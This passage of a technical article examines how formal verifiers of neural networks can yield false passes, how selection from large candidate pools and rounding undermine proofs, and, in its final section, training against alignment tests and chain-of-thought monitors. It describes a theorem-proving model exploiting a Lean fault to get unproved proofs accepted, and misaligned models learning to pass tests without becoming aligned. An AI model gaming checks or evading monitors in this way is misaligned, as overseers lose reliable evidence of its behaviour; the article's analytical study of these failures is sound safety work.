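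Certified training itself causes a larger loss of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues say that networks trained this way generally perform far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. The loss grows with the radius. In the competition's figures, CNN-7 classifies 83.54 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly after training for radius 2/255, but only 57.19 per cent for 8/255.

Choosing a network that is easy to verify may reduce performance less if the network's size can change. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, trained policies for Atari games with binarised networks, whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1. Earlier work had found that verification scales better for such networks. In Breakout, an ordinary network scored 163 on average and a binarised one with the same architecture scored 67. With two more layers,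 the binarised network scored 156 and still used only about one twenty-first of the ordinary network's memory. In Enduro, the three scores were 501, 33 and 488. A developer who screened a pool of equal-sized networks for ease of verification would have lost much of the score, but a larger binarised network would have avoided most of that loss.

### Networks shaped for one verifier's bounds

If certified training fits a network to one kind of bound, a different verifier may rank the networks differently. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds but does not split. They also searched for counterexamples. The share of images for which they found none is an upper limit on the share that any sound verifier could certify.

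The table covers three methods at radius 2/255. Plain IBP training uses interval bounds over the whole range. MTL-IBP combines the loss from those bounds with the loss on altered images that a search found to be difficult. SABR calculates bounds only for a small box around such an image, not the whole range. The last column gives results from the original papers, obtained with verifiers that also split.

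| Training method | Standard accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Upper limit from search | Proved with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | at most 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 63.24% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 62.84% |

The IBP network looks best with CROWN alone but comes last with splitting, because no sound verifier could prove more than 57.50 per cent for it. A developer who screened with CROWN alone, which takes less compute, would have chosen a network that is almost 13 points less accurate than the MTL-IBP network and almost certainly less robust, even though all the proofs would have been correct. The last column describes the original networks, not the retrained copies, but the gap of over 5 points is much larger than the variation Kaulen and colleagues found between training runs.

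Within a single training method, the fast and the thorough verifier often rank networks similarly. Kaulen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the two, where 1 means the same order. The average over 12 combinations of method, data set and radius was 0.76. The correlation was 1 for IBP at radius 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where there were ten networks, too few to distinguish 0.33 from no correlation. The comparison includes only networks that had already done well with the fast verifier, which tends to lower the correlation.

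The bounds that are best for proving a property of a finished network are not necessarily the best ones for training it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that networks trained with loose interval bounds ended up with higher certified robustness than those trained with tighter ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss. With tighter bounds, a small change in the weights can make the loss jump or change direction sharply, so training by small steps has trouble finding good weights.

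### The proofs survive selection, but the average may not

CNN-7 has proofs for 6,604 test images, and they hold regardless of how its developer chose it. But they cover only small changes to those images, and users will supply different images. Certified accuracy is an estimate of how often the verifier would find a proof for a new image, and like any test score, it tends to be too high for the best of many candidates.

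With 10,000 images and a certified accuracy of 66 per cent, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34/10,000), or 0.47 points. If the sampling errors of 300 equally good networks were independent, the highest score would be about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.4 points, too high. In practice, the networks are tested on the same images, so they share much of their sampling error. If any two of them differ on 10 per cent of the images, the part of the error that differs between networks is about 0.22 points, and the overestimate falls to about 0.6 points. That is far too small to explain CNN-7's lead of 5.76 points, but it is comparable to many differences between good training settings.

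Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method over 300 trials and chose the settings by results on the test images, as is common in the field. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. At radius 2/255, the resulting networks always did worse on the test images than the networks tuned on those images. Selection bias may not explain the whole difference, because the validation images came from the training set, which could have left the networks with a fifth less training data.

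An advantage that comes from luck in training, by contrast, stays with the deployed network, because it is in the weights. The developer loses it only by training the network again. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points.

Small test sets make the bias much larger. Le and Cao compared each seed's result on 50 images with its result on another 50. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the best seed on one half was almost sure to do well on the other. They also trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars. For these, the correlation was only 0.311 at one radius, where the standard deviation between seeds was 5.9 points. The best of ten such seeds would lead the average by about 9 points on all 100 images, but the low correlation implies a lead of only about 4 points on new images.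 This correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only ten seeds.

Le and Cao conclude that picking the most certifiable seed is unsound. This is too strong for the proofs, which concern one particular network, but it is fair for the average if the developer reports it on the same images used to choose the seed. The developer can fix this in the usual way, by choosing the network on 5,000 images and verifying it on the other 5,000. Verifying the second half would take about 66 hours at the 47 seconds per image that Kaulen and colleagues report for MTL-IBP networks at radius 2/255.

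A developer could also run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. A proof would then cover that specific image, so the bias in the average would not affect it. But 47 seconds is too long for many uses. Also, without the correct label, the verifier can only prove that small changes do not alter the network's answer, which may be wrong.

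## False passes: verifier bugs and what they do to a large pool

The argument that a proof survives selection requires a sound verifier, but a program that implements a sound method can still have a bug. If the bug makes the program report "proved" for a model that violates the property, that model is a false pass.

False passes are hard to notice because a "proved" verdict, unlike a counterexample, usually comes with nothing an outsider can check. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition. One benchmark used vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as language models. The team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in the benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an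 outside solver.

### How often verifiers err

To measure such errors, Zhou and colleagues needed properties they knew to be false. They built 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them, keeping only those that standard searches could not find. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of the 206 properties is wrong. They tested four verifiers, including two yearly versions of one, and ran two of the four with both kinds of splitting (on neurons and on inputs). The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for each network.

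| Verifier | False proofs | Planted counterexamples in networks it supports | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | None |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh, vision transformers |
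| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | None |

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 14 per cent of the planted counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN for about 5 per cent at worst. The rates in an ordinary pool should be lower, because many bad models violate a property in ways that a quick search can find. Verifiers often run such a search first, so they report "violated" for these models before the faulty code runs.

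Zero false proofs is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that always ran out of time would also score zero. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples, so it left all 186 properties undecided.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how serious a bug has to be before their benchmark reveals it. They deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT discard a random share of the new regions each tool creates when it splits a problem. The tool never checks those regions, so it misses any counterexample inside them. On four of the networks, neither tool gave a false proof until it was discarding at least 38 per cent of the new regions. A verifier with a subtler bug could therefore get a perfect score.

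The original errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a single bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to calculate their bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and output the average of the values inside it. The width of the window and the distance it moves at each step are separate settings. If the step is shorter than the width, the windows overlap and a value can count towards several averages. The library treated the two settings as equal even when they differed, so it calculated bounds for a layer that the network did not have, and it gave no warning.

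Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the error, and both verifiers adopted the correction. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, although its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver. The 2024 version made none of these errors but cannot process vision transformers.

The 2026 competition provides broader but less precise evidence. Ladner and colleagues list the number of incorrect results for each tool in the main track, but this count also includes missing counterexamples, where a tool reported "violated" without supplying a valid one.

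| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

The other five tools (Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v) had none.

The list overstates the danger because it also counts missing counterexamples, which cannot cause a false pass. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of the 1,135 entries. On one benchmark of 21 properties, it received 18 penalties. The two leading tools each proved eight of those properties, so at most 13 can be false, and at least five of Agate's penalties must have had a cause other than a false proof.

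The list can also miss false proofs, because the organisers count a proof as incorrect only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 vision-transformer properties, ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and reached no verdict on the rest. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may be better at such networks, but it would have received the same score if some of its extra proofs were false, as Marabou's were in 2023.

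### The share of survivors that have the property

Suppose that a share p of the candidates in a pool are good, meaning that they have the property. The verifier passes a good candidate with probability T and a bad one with probability F, the false-pass rate. Out of n candidates, pn are good, and on average pTn of these pass. The other (1 − p)n are bad, and on average (1 − p)Fn of these pass. The share of survivors that really have the property is therefore

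pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If the verifier is sound, F is zero and the share is 1, however rare good candidates are.

Suppose a hypothetical pool has the same proportions as the 780 Turtlebot policies, 2 good and 778 bad, and the verifier passes every good candidate (T = 1). If F is 1 per cent, an average of 7.78 bad candidates pass along with the 2 good ones, and about 80 per cent of the survivors are false passes. If F is 0.1 per cent, an average of 0.778 bad candidates pass, and the share of false passes falls to about 28 per cent. These error rates are invented. In the real study, the verifier found a counterexample for each of the 778 policies that failed.

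The formula is easier to apply as odds. Before screening, the odds that a candidate is good are p to 1 − p, or 1 to 389 in this pool. A pass multiplies the odds by T/F. If F is 1 per cent, the odds become 100 to 389, still well below even. In a pool where half the candidates are good, the same verifier gives odds of 100 to 1, and only about 1 per cent of survivors are false passes. So a developer cannot judge a pass from the verifier's error rate alone. To keep false passes below 5 per cent of survivors in the pool of 780, F must be below about 1 in 7,400.

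Undecided verdicts on good candidates lose the developer good models, and if the verifier is unsound (F above zero), they also raise the share of survivors that are false passes. For example, if the verifier times out on half of the good candidates, only one good model survives on average, and with F at 1 per cent the share of false passes rises from 80 to 89 per cent.

### What a larger pool changes

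If p, T and F stay the same, a larger pool does not change the expected proportions. With F at 0.1 per cent, ten times as many candidates give 20 good survivors and about 7.8 false passes instead of 2 and 0.78, so false passes make up 28 per cent of the expected survivors in both cases. That is the share across many pools combined. In a single pool of 780, a survivor picked at random has about a 22 per cent chance of being a false pass. The combined share is higher because pools with more false passes also contribute more survivors. Training candidates one at a time and stopping at the first pass still leaves a 28 per cent chance that the pass is false, because each new candidate has probability pT of being a good pass and (1 − p)F of being a false one.

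The chance of at least one false pass does grow with the number of bad candidates, as it did with repeated statistical tests. If F is 0.1 per cent and the errors are independent, this chance is about 10 per cent for 100 bad candidates, 54 per cent for 778 and more than 99.9 per cent for 7,780.

This matters when the developer does not choose among the survivors at random. Suppose the developer deploys the robot policy that reaches its target fastest. A policy that cuts close to obstacles may be both faster and unsafe, so a single false pass among the survivors could easily be the fastest and get deployed. Wan and colleagues' result about safety gates describes the worst case, in which the selector picks a false pass whenever there is one. The chance of deploying an unsafe policy then grows with the size of the pool.

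A pass that follows many failures is more likely to be false, because a long run of failures suggests that good candidates are rare. Suppose the verifier passes 1 per cent of bad candidates (F = 0.01) and every good one (T = 1). A developer thinks a task is equally likely to be easy, with half of all candidates good, or hard, with 1 in 1,000 good. If the first candidate passes, the task is probably easy, and the chance that the pass is false is about 3 per cent. If 99 candidates fail and the hundredth passes, the task is almost certainly hard, and the chance is about 91 per cent.

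### Bugs tied to an architecture

These calculations assume that each bad candidate has an independent chance of passing, but errors from real bugs are not independent. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for 10 of the 20 planted counterexamples in networks with average pooling and for none of the 186 in other networks. Among the pooling networks, it gave false proofs for all nine planted counterexamples in one network and for none of the ten in another. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with five different random seeds, it gave the same false proofs every time.

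The competition's errors also clustered by benchmark. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on one benchmark that uses two small sentence classifiers with the same architecture. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from one other benchmark.

A candidate pool often consists of one architecture trained with many seeds, so a bug that depends on architecture can affect every model in it. Suppose a verifier works correctly for 99 architectures out of 100 and passes every model of the remaining one. Its average false-pass rate over bad models is 1 per cent, as in the first calculation. But the chance that a pool of 780 policies with a single architecture contains any false passes is now 1 per cent rather than nearly 100 per cent. If it does contain any, it contains 778, so almost every survivor is bad and no sensible way of choosing among them is likely to help.

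In that extreme case, the developer would at least have a warning, because a verifier that suddenly passes all 780 candidates looks broken. A bug that lets through one bad candidate in twenty would be much harder to spot.

In a pool with several architectures, screening favours the one that triggers the bug. Suppose that 78 of the 780 policies use average pooling, and that the verifier falsely passes half of those and no others. The survivors are then 39 false passes and the 2 good policies, so 95 per cent of them are bad and nearly all use average pooling. A developer might conclude that average pooling makes policies safer and train more of them. This could happen even if the verdicts are never used in training. Training on the verdicts can push models towards the checker's errors more directly.

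### What happens when language models resample answers

The same arithmetic applies when a language model generates many candidate answers and submits one that passes a check. These checkers are usually much weaker than formal verifiers, but researchers often know the correct answers, so they can measure the error rates directly.

An early study of this, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), used computer programs. The researchers had language models write programs and accepted those that passed a few unit tests, which compare a program's outputs with the expected ones. They then used a larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Generating more programs makes it more likely that one passes, but does not make the passing programs more reliable, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct.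 For several weaker models of the time, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could have matched it.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program submitted. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and passes on hard problems are more often false. This is also why the hundredth candidate was more suspect than the first.

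Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the ceiling exactly. In the notation used above, a single answer passes with probability s = pT + (1 − p)F. If the system submits a random answer from those that pass, the probability of submitting a correct one after N attempts is

(pT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are good, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

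Even a modest verifier error rate can remove much of the benefit of selection. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a small language model answer 512 school mathematics problems 32 times each and used a checker to select one answer per problem. With a perfect checker, 77.2 per cent of the selected answers were correct. When Hou reversed a random 10 per cent of the checker's verdicts, the figure fell to 53.1 per cent. With 30 per cent reversed, it fell to 28.7 per cent, not far above the model's 20.9 per cent without selection.

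For 10 per cent reversed verdicts, the formula with p = 0.209, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 gives 70 per cent, while Hou measured 53.1 per cent. The formula gives a higher figure because the problems vary in difficulty. On the hardest problems, p is close to zero and almost every pass is false. The easy problems cannot offset this, because their share of correct passes cannot exceed 100 per cent. Using an average p therefore overstates how well selection works when a developer selects separately for tasks of differing difficulty.

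The false-pass rate also depends on which model writes the candidates. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar finds that F ranged from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. Both findings can hold because weaker models write many more wrong programs, so more of them can pass even when F is small. Suppose the strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, and T is 1. Then about 3 per cent of the strong model's passes are false, compared with about 12 per cent of the weak one's. Iyengar concludes that developers should remeasure a checker's error rates whenever they change the model that writes the candidates.

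Selection can make an earlier measurement out of date. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) studied signals that predict whether a language model's reasoning has led to a correct answer, including a probe that reads the model's internal state. Balaji set a threshold for each signal so that, with high confidence, the answers above it would be wrong no more often than a target rate, then used the same signal to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each problem. For the probe on one model, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 times the target without selection to 1.52 times with it. The error rate exceeded the target in three of the four combinations of model and signal that accepted answers often enough to measure. Setting the threshold on answers selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then accepted at most 0.5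 per cent of answers.

Balaji also describes a procedure that rarely makes mistakes overall but is usually wrong when it gives a positive result. In one simulation, it certified a threshold in only 0.4 per cent of runs, and 69 per cent of those certificates were wrong, although usually by a small amount, so only about 0.3 per cent of all runs produced a wrong certificate. A developer who sees only the certificates would face the 69 per cent error rate, just as a developer who sees only survivors would face the 80 per cent rate in the pool of 780.

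### The verified network and the one that runs

Even a correct proof can fail to cover the deployed model, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Rounding makes the output depend on the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. Their second example shows that order matters even in double precision, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

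The order in which a network adds up the terms for each neuron depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds calculated for one order, with careful rounding, contain the network's rounded output for that order but may not contain its output for another. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general. Obvious shortcuts, such as adding from largest to smallest, do not always find it.

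These differences are usually tiny, so they matter most when a proof holds by a very small margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such cases in networks that nobody had tampered with. Standard software misclassified some images even though the verifier MIPVerify had reported that no such images existed. The software could compute the same layer in several ways, and because their rounding errors differed, each way misclassified its own set of images. People can also deliberately build networks that behave well in the arithmetic a verifier assumes and badly in deployment. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on such networks, and none caught all of them.

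For an ordinary network, the developer can ask for a proof with a margin. For example, the property might require the correct answer's score to lead by at least 0.001 instead of merely being highest. The proof then holds despite any rounding error that changes the lead by less than that. To be certain, the developer also needs a bound on the rounding error, but even without one the margin removes the narrowest proofs. (The margin in the Turtlebot study worked in the opposite direction, because it allowed violations below a set size.)

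The competition's rules allow for such differences. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample that falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network still earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same property without either receiving a penalty.

Larger differences arise when the developer changes a model after screening. Quantization, for example, stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and computation. Suppose the output y = 0.74x1 − 0.36x2 has to stay above zero for x1 in [1, 2] and x2 in [0, 2]. Its lowest value is 0.74 − 0.72 = 0.02, so the property holds. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.7 and 0.4, and the lowest value becomes 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The proof was correct for the original model, but the developer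 has deployed the rounded one. Removing small weights or training the model a little longer can have the same effect.

A developer who intends to quantize should therefore quantize the candidates before screening them. Otherwise, the developer must verify the chosen survivor again after quantizing it. If only 2 of 780 candidates survived the first verification, a failure in the second could leave the developer with nothing to deploy.

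### Checkable proofs, second verifiers and deployed arithmetic

A developer can test a verifier on planted counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues did. These tests reveal bugs well, but they cannot easily show that F is low enough for a pool in which good candidates are rare. If errors are independent, a verifier would have to face about 22,000 planted counterexamples without producing a false proof to show with 95 per cent confidence that F is below the 1 in 7,400 needed for the pool of 780. Bugs also tend to affect particular architectures, so the result would apply only to architectures like those tested.

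A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For instance, if the verifier split the input set into pieces, the checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole set and that the bounds are correct on each piece. A bug in the verifier should then produce a proof that fails the check instead of a false pass. This suits screening because the developer needs to check only the survivors' proofs. In the hypothetical pool with F at 1 per cent, that means checking about ten models instead of 780.

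The main obstacle is availability. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing systems are tied to particular verifiers and cannot check the verdicts of most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so a tool can still earn points for a proof that nobody else can inspect. The checker may also have bugs, although a short program is easier to get right than a fast verifier. If the proof is about a real-number network, checking it does not rule out problems caused by rounding.

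If no proof-producing verifier supports the network, the developer can run a second ordinary verifier on the survivors. Suppose the two verifiers err independently and each falsely passes 1 per cent of bad candidates. Together they pass 0.01 per cent of bad candidates, and the share of false passes in the pool of 780 falls from 80 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The benefit depends on the two verifiers making different mistakes. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different research groups, but both gave false proofs for the same ten properties when run with neuron splitting, because they used the same library. A developer who ran both would have gained false confidence. It is worth checking which libraries and solvers a second verifier shares with the first before relying on it.

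Language models that judge answers also tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight such judges on mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent for correct ones, a smaller proportional increase. But on a set of science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of submitted answers that were correct rose by up to 4.8 points. The formula explains both results, since extra checks raise the ceiling only if they lower F/T.

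Requiring two formal verifiers to agree cannot raise F, but it can lower T considerably. On the simplest convolutional networks in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45 per cent of the properties without planted counterexamples, while PyRAT proved 25 per cent. Requiring proofs from both would reduce the 45 per cent by at least 20 percentage points. In a pool with only two good candidates, adding the second verifier might leave no passing candidates.

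Separate verifiers are at least becoming easier to write. AI wrote the code for Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. The tool proved 1,947 properties in the main track and had no recorded errors.

A proof checker or second verifier that works with real numbers does not account for rounding in the deployed system. To do so, a verifier has to follow the calculation that the system performs. Szász and colleagues show that this is possible when the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The developer then has to prevent the hardware and software from changing the order, and a new processor or software library may require a new proof.

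Integer arithmetic avoids much of this difficulty because adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest verifying quantized networks, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, as a route to proofs that hold in deployment. A developer who quantizes the candidates before screening could get a smaller model and a proof about the exact calculation that will run. However, the verifier needs new code to support this arithmetic, and that code must be tested for false proofs like the rest of the verifier.

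## Discarding failures or training on them: proof checkers and misalignment tests

When a model fails a check, the developer can discard it or train on the verdict, penalizing failures or rewarding passes to change the weights until the model passes. The second option is called training against the checker. It often costs less than screening, because the developer discards fewer finished models. But it changes which models reach the check, so a pass may not mean the same thing as it does under screening alone.

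### A test that is right nine times out of ten

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises an example about alignment that Matt MacDermott used in 2025 to explain the difference. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.) A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Nobody knows how to write this as a precise property for a verifier, so developers have to use proxies, which are measurable substitutes for the quality they want.

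In the example, 10 per cent of the models a developer trains are aligned. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards failing models until one passes, that model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a small change to any failing model's weights can make it pass without changing whether it is aligned. Training can then remove the penalty without making a misaligned model aligned, which would take a much larger change. All 100 models pass and 10 of them are aligned, so the developer learns nothing from the test. MacDermott thinks 10 per cent is the likely result but not a certain one, since nobody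 can say exactly how a penalty will alter training.

The 50 per cent figure depends on having a good test and a pool with a reasonable share of aligned models. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, screening raises the aligned share to about 2 per cent (odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99). Several weak tests can together make a strong one if their errors are independent. Five tests of this quality would multiply the odds by 32, and a model that passed all five would have about a 24 per cent chance of being aligned. But tests often miss the same problems, as the two verifiers that used the same faulty library did.

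The calculation also treats each model as a separate draw from the pool, but models from one developer have a lot in common. At the opposite extreme, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of the developer's models are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none are. Each failure then makes a later pass less convincing, as it did with a faulty verifier. The passing model is aligned with probability 50 per cent at the first attempt, 10 per cent at the second and 1.2 per cent at the third. A developer who keeps training models until one passes will end up with an aligned model 10 per cent of the time, the same as with no test. Discarding failures therefore helps only if some of the models the developer might train are aligned and others are not.

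### When training on the test is the better choice

Training on a test can still work better than screening with it if training makes more of the models aligned. However the developer produced the pool, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned models. In MacDermott's example, screening starts from odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test might reduce the ratio to 1, so that a pass is no evidence of alignment, but raise the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. Training would then be better than screening. If the ratio were still 3 after training, a share of 25 per cent would be enough to match screening.

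Such an increase is most plausible early in training. A weak model may be able to pass a test only by behaving as intended, while a more capable one could pass by recognising the test. Rewarding passes early might therefore instil good habits, even if the test is useless by the end of training. This would help only if the habits survived the rest of training.

Screening is also expensive. In the first example 18 per cent of models pass, so a developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. Few developers can afford to do that with their largest models. If there is only enough money for one training run, raising the share of aligned models is worth more than preserving a test whose failures the developer would have to ignore.

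*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation. It argues mainly that developers already train on proxies, because standard methods reward answers that a human or an AI judge rates highly. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why training on a model's behaviour should be acceptable and training on its internal state forbidden. He thinks whether to treat them differently depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

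So the disagreement is mostly about MacDermott's assumption that a misaligned model can learn to pass the test more easily than it can become aligned. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tests.

### A fault in Lean

Formal proof checking offers a way to examine this, because a stricter check can later identify the false passes. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel does the final checking. Developers often train language models to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way.

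A gap in a Lean proof can be filled with "sorry", which makes Lean assume the missing step. The file still compiles, but Lean prints a warning that the proof is unfinished. In versions before 4.20, the command "apply?" could leave a similar gap without triggering the warning if a particular kind of type mismatch occurred at the same time. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's accepted proofs relied on this fault. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and two were for problems from the Putnam university competition.

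Vamshi and Yang (2026) write in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that DeepSeek's researchers had reported the exploit themselves in 2025. Vamshi and Yang ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on the Putnam problems, using Lean 4.15, which still had the fault. For every proof that compiled, they listed the axioms it depended on. A proof with a hidden gap depends on the extra axiom that "sorry" introduces, so the list reveals the gap even when there is no warning.

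They produced proofs in two ways. In plain sampling, the model attempts each problem a fixed number of times. In tree search, the model also proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, and the program devotes more attempts to the steps that have led to proofs that compile or that a second model rates as promising. The table gives the number of accepted proofs that the audit removed.

| Method | 32 attempts per problem | 128 attempts per problem |
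|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4 | 8 |
| Tree search | 11 | 19 |

More attempts produced more false passes, as expected with an imperfect checker. Tree search produced more than twice as many as plain sampling. Tree search does not change the model's weights, but it uses the checker's verdicts to choose what to try next, so a branch that leads to the exploit can receive more attempts. That would explain the difference, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute it to the search, and the search also gives the model different prompts, which could be another cause.

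These counts come from a finished model, so they do not measure how much the reward contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the model with its version from before reinforcement learning. Still, there is good reason to expect a large effect, because a false proof earns the same reward as a real one, and training makes whatever earned the reward more common. A trick that works on many theorems can also earn rewards far more often than a mathematical idea that works on five.

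Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, saying that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. This may be too strong, because training can only reinforce a trick that the model has tried at least once. Vamshi and Yang describe an exploit by DeepSeek's prover but not by the other two provers in their study, which had also learned from a proof checker's verdicts.

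In these cases, the checker selects proofs rather than policies. A proof has no behaviour beyond what the checker examines, and anyone can recheck saved proofs with a repaired version of Lean and discard any that fail. A policy, however, will meet inputs that the verified properties don't cover, and if it passed because of a fault in the verifier, the developer may find out only after deployment.

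The effect on the false-pass rate does carry over. The calculations for a faulty verifier assumed that bad candidates pass at some fixed rate, such as 1 in 1,000. If the developer trains on the verdicts, that rate can rise during training, because each false pass makes similar ones more likely. A rate measured on models that never trained against the checker is therefore weak evidence about the rate for models that did. A correct checker avoids this problem for policies as well as proofs, because it produces no false passes to reinforce.

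### Theorems that say the wrong thing

Even a correct checker shows only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mismatches in five Lean benchmarks, which contained 10,318 problems, counting all versions and copies. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without any error message.

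The program could certify the defect for 398 of the warnings. Some of these warnings concerned false statements, which no prover could have proved. Others concerned statements with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. For instance, a problem in the CombiBench collection once included a condition that nothing could satisfy, so a prover could solve it without doing any of the intended mathematics. More than half of the 398 defects were in one benchmark, ProverBench, where 199 warnings concerned an axiom or a placeholder. The total counts the same defect again in each copy of a benchmark, so it is not an error rate.

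Such defects can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When a statement is weaker than intended, scores rise instead. The AI system Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a weaker formulation than Erdős had in mind, and people noticed the mistake in the formal statement only because the proof was trivial.

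A property for a policy can go wrong in the same ways. If the ranges that define the input set X contradict each other, X is empty and every policy passes. The developer would probably notice that. A property that is only slightly too weak is harder to spot, and its effect depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Some of the policies that pass screening will also do what the developer wanted, in whatever proportion training produced them. Training against the checker rewards only the weak property, so it may turn a policy that would have failed into one that satisfies the property without doing what the developer wanted.

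Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend closing the loopholes in checking by using a repaired version of Lean and inspecting the axioms behind each proof. They also want the strictest available check to decide the reward during training, not only the final score. A strict check used only at the end would catch the false proofs, but the developer would already have spent the training budget teaching the model to write them. For unsolved problems, they advise against the usual practice of stating the theorem with "sorry" as its proof, because this adds the theorem to the list of known facts and lets a prover "prove" it by citing it.

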